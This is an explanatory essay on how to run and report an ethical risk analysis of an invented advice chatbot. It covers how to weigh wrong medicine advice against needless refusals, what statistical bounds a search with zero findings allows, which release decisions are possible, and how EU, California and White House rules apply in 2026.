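Some scoring systems have an answer to these questions built in. *Ethical Risk Assessment of the Data Harnessing Process of LLM* (Khan and Prithula, 2025) proposes one for the collection of training data. It ranks harm to individuals first, followed by harm to the environment, animals and organisations, and it treats intentional harm as worse than unintentional harm. Such a ranking can put a user's health above the company's reputation, but it cannot determine which of two harms to individuals is worse or how many small harms equal one large one.

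### How the weights change the ranking

Suppose the invented chatbot, which has 1 million conversations a day, gives wrong advice about a prescribed medicine (harm A) in 0.05% of them, or 500 a day. It refuses needlessly (harm B) in 2%, or 20,000 a day. To compare the two harms, the analyst needs a weight, the number of cases of B that would be as bad as one case of A.

| Weight of one case of A | Total for A | Total for B | Ranks first |
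|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10,000 | 20,000 | B |
| 40 | 20,000 | 20,000 | Tie |
| 100 | 50,000 | 20,000 | A |

People with the same values may still choose different weights. Suppose two advisers agree that an injury from the wrong medicine is as bad as 5,000 needless refusals. One thinks that one wrong answer in 50 leads to an injury, so she gives a wrong answer 100 times the weight of a needless refusal. The other thinks it is one in 250, so he gives it 20 times the weight. A study of users could settle this disagreement about how often injuries happen, but no study could settle a disagreement about how many needless refusals are as bad as an injury.

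Different people should therefore set the two parts of the weight. Pharmacists and researchers can estimate how often wrong advice leads to injury. How bad an injury is compared with a refusal is a question of values, and neither the analyst nor the company's engineers have special authority to answer it. The company could put it to a panel that includes people who take regular medicines and people who could be hurt without using the product. The directors answer for the decision, so they should formally adopt the weights, and do so before they see the results. Otherwise, anyone who wants to put off an expensive repair can pick the weight that ranks it second.

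The result is clearest when reported as a threshold weight, the point at which the ranking changes. Here, A ranks first if one case of A is more than 40 times as bad as one case of B, and readers can judge for themselves whether it is. The report should also show how much this threshold depends on the sample. If the 0.05% came from 5 cases in 10,000 random conversations, the true number of cases a day could plausibly be from about 160 to 1,170. The threshold would then lie between about 17 and 125, a range that includes both advisers' weights.

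Some people reject the whole method because they think no number of small annoyances can outweigh a death. The company can partly accommodate them by setting fixed limits for the worst harms, such as describing a suicide method to a suicidal user, and using weights for the rest.

People who agree on a ranking of harms must still decide what to repair first, since some harms are easier to reduce than others. Suppose a month of engineering could prevent either 80% of A or 10% of B. At a weight of 20, B is the larger problem, but working on A would remove 8,000 points of harm a day and working on B only 2,000.

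The repair may also make the model refuse more often. If it prevents 400 cases of A but causes 12,000 extra refusals, that is 30 extra refusals for each case prevented. This is worthwhile if one case of A is weighted as equal to 100 refusals, but not if it is weighted as equal to 20.

### What zero findings allow

An analyst often looks for a harm and finds no cases at all. If the harm occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance that n random conversations contain none is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For all but very small samples, it is close to

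3 / n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

With 300 clean conversations, the bound is 1%, which for the invented chatbot still allows 10,000 cases a day. Harm A occurs 500 times a day, yet about 86% of samples this size would contain no instance of it. It takes 3,000 clean conversations to lower the bound to 1,000 cases a day, and 30,000 to lower it to 100. The analyst can also start from the number of cases a day the company could accept and calculate the sample size needed.

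If the readers or the automated judge catch only 80% of cases, the bound for 300 conversations rises from 1% to 1.25%. Several conversations from the same user provide less information than the same number from different users. If 300 conversations came from only 30 people, it would be safer to treat them as 30 observations. If the analyst finds a single case, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

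The bound holds only if the test questions are a random sample of real use. Testers who write 300 questions about medicines will probably spell the drug names correctly and put all the facts in the first message, whereas real users may misspell a name, or mention in the tenth message that they are pregnant. Writing 30,000 more questions of the same kind would not bound how often the model fails those users.

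A company that finds no cases of a harm should publish that result with the sample size and an upper bound on the rate. The evidence then supports a modest claim, such as "We found no cases in 300 random conversations, so the rate is probably below 1%."

### The possible decisions

| Decision | When it fits | Example for the invented chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Every serious harm is below its limit, and the sample was large enough to show it | Give the new version to everyone |
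| Restrict | The harm falls mainly on one group or comes from one topic | Turn memory off for teenagers |
| Redesign | The cause is known and the company can remove it | Have the chatbot ask what else the user takes before it answers a question about medicines |
| Monitor | The rate is uncertain and the harm is reversible | Give the new version to 1% of users and read a sample every week |
| Withdraw | The harm is severe and nobody can fix it quickly | Take down the feature that causes it |

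A company can combine these, for instance by restricting a feature while it redesigns it. It also needs a default for when the evidence is too weak to support any of them. In practice, a product already on sale usually stays on sale and a new one waits, so the same evidence can lead to opposite results. Choosing the default by the severity of the possible harm would be more consistent, so that a feature that might kill people stays off until there is evidence that it is safe.

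Monitoring is the easiest decision to misuse, because the company can announce it and change nothing. It also works slowly for rare harms. If the company reads 1,000 random conversations a week, it will find about one case of harm A every two weeks. If the rate doubled, the company would probably take about four months to notice. A monitoring plan therefore needs a large enough sample, a threshold that triggers action, and a named person with the authority to act.

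Withdrawal can also hurt people. Some users will go to a worse chatbot, and those who have become attached to this one may be distressed, as the trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests. Users deserve some notice unless the danger is urgent. The company should also weigh the product's benefits to them before it withdraws anything. But those benefits do not compensate people outside the conversation, so the company cannot dismiss a husband's complaint because his wife is grateful for good advice about her back.

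### What the report should contain

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Version | The model, the system prompt, the memory and filter settings, and the dates of testing |
| Access | Whether the analyst saw the app, the bare model, the logs or internal records, and what the company refused to show |
| Prompts | Where the conversations came from, who chose them, and how many times each prompt was sent |
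| Standard | The full scoring rules and the weights, with the date on which they were fixed |
| Raters | Who they were, how far they agreed, and how an automated judge compared with them |
| Uncertainty | A range for every rate, and any correction for false positives |
| Null results | Every harm that the analyst looked for and did not find, with the upper bound |
| Conflicts of interest | Who paid, who has ties to the company or a rival, and who could change the text |
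| Date of retest | A fixed date, and the events that would bring it forward |

Without null results, a reader cannot tell whether the chatbot never encouraged self-harm in the sample or whether nobody checked. These results are easy to leave out because they are dull to read. Readers also need to know what access the analyst had, because someone who could use only the public app may have missed a fault that a few hours with the logs would have revealed.

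Brundage and colleagues, who make related proposals for auditing company practices, recommend letting the company correct factual errors in a report without letting it influence the conclusions. They also suggest thorough periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, and an immediate review after a new release or a serious incident. For the invented chatbot, a new model or a rewritten system prompt should trigger a retest even if the next scheduled retest is months away.

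### What the rules require in December 2026

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act contains two kinds of assessment that resemble an ethical risk analysis. The first is the fundamental rights impact assessment. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, it applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for certain financial decisions, when they start using a high-risk system. High-risk uses include sorting job applications and scoring people's credit. The assessment has to describe how and how often the organisation will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to them, how people will oversee the system, and what the organisation will do if harm occurs. The organisation then sends the results to the supervising authority on a standard form.

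Companies and public bodies do not have to do this assessment yet. The rules for these high-risk uses begin to apply on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. The company behind the invented chatbot would probably not need to do an assessment even after that date, because general advice from a private company is not on the list of high-risk uses.

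The second kind applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires them to evaluate their models by standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, to find and reduce systemic risks. These are large-scale risks that come from a model's advanced capabilities or wide reach, including harm to public health and fundamental rights. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* adds a duty to report incidents. The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later.

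The Act also bans some practices outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, both banned since February 2025. An analysis that found a chatbot used guilt to make lonely users pay could therefore become evidence against the company. A ban on systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026.

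A 2026 amending law, published on EUR-Lex, changed who enforces the Act. With some exceptions, the EU's AI Office is now the sole enforcer for products whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It can inspect the company's premises, appoint independent auditors, and order the company to keep its data, give access to the system and explain it. A company that obstructs an investigation can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

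The AI Office is also in charge when a chatbot is part of a very large online platform or search engine, or counts as one itself. In these cases, the first step is the risk assessment and outside audit that the EU's Digital Services Act already requires. That law covers serious effects on people's physical and mental well-being, so it is probably the closest match among EU rules to an ethical risk analysis.

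#### California

California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. As passed in 2025, it covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. The law might cover the invented chatbot because of its memory, even though its makers market it as a source of advice.

The operator must have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm that includes referring at-risk users to a crisis service. It must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. For users it knows to be minors, it must also take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

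From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made. That number will be hard to interpret because it rises both when more users are in danger and when the chatbot offers a helpline to people who only mentioned a sad film. It also leaves out every user whose danger the chatbot missed. An ethical risk analysis could estimate the missed cases, but the law does not require one.

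#### The White House accord

In September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The auditor is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended".

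*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an outside auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same day. The pledges are voluntary and include no deadline for the auditors to finish.

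The accord lists cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems. Because these are examples, an auditor could also examine sycophancy or emotional dependence, but a company could leave those out without breaking its commitment.

#### Where an ethical risk analysis would count

No rule in the table requires a document called an ethical risk analysis, but parts of one could be useful under most of them.

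| Rule | Use of an ethical risk analysis |
|---|---|
| AI Act, rights assessment | Could supply the groups affected and the risks to them, if it studied the organisation's own use of the system |
| AI Act, systemic risks | Could support the part on public health and rights, alongside adversarial testing |
| Digital Services Act | Could supply much of the evidence on users' well-being |
| California's law | Could test whether the suicide protocol works, but has no place of its own in the annual report |
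| White House accord | Depends on what the company and its auditor agree to examine |

It would not prove that a company complies with the AI Act. Under the Act, authorities presume compliance only when a company follows an official European standard. By October 2026 there was one such standard, which covered quality management, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

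### When an assessment becomes paperwork

Critics fear that assessments like these protect companies more than users. Suppose a user of the invented chatbot stops her heart medicine on its advice and dies. In court, the company's lawyers produce a 90-page analysis to show that the company took the risk seriously. The analysis had identified the problem but given it a low weight and recommended monitoring, so the chatbot kept giving the same advice.

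Article 27 of the AI Act requires organisations to describe the risks and notify the authority, but sets no level of risk at which they must stop. In similar cases, they can also reuse an earlier assessment, including one by the system's provider. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) questions whether this approach protects people adequately, and argues that AI can affect more rights than the 23 the Act identifies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the White House accord's message to companies as "police yourselves". Brundage and colleagues, who support audits, also warn that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise".

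Publication makes this harder, because outsiders can see which harms the company left out and which weights it chose. But a company that has to publish everything it finds may prefer not to look for harms, and a full transcript of a successful attack would help other attackers. Brundage and colleagues accept a shortened public version as long as the board, and in some cases the regulator, gets the full one. The public version should at least list every harm studied and the kinds of material removed.

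Outside access can stop a company from choosing conversations that make it look good, because an independent analyst draws the sample. But the company usually pays the analyst, and an analyst who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and a body that inspects the auditors, like the one the United States has for auditors of company accounts.

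Thresholds fixed in advance are the most important of the three, because publication and access can reveal a harm without obliging anyone to act. The company could commit to switching off medical advice within two days if the upper end of the plausible range for harm A exceeds 1,000 cases a day. With 5 cases in 10,000 conversations, the upper end is about 1,170, so the company switches the feature off. With 10 cases in 20,000 conversations, the estimate is still 500 a day, but the upper end falls to about 920 and the feature stays on. This rule gives the company a reason to measure more, whereas a rule based only on confirmed cases would give it a reason not to look. The company could still choose a threshold so high that it never has to act, so it should publish the threshold before the study begins, while outsiders can still object.
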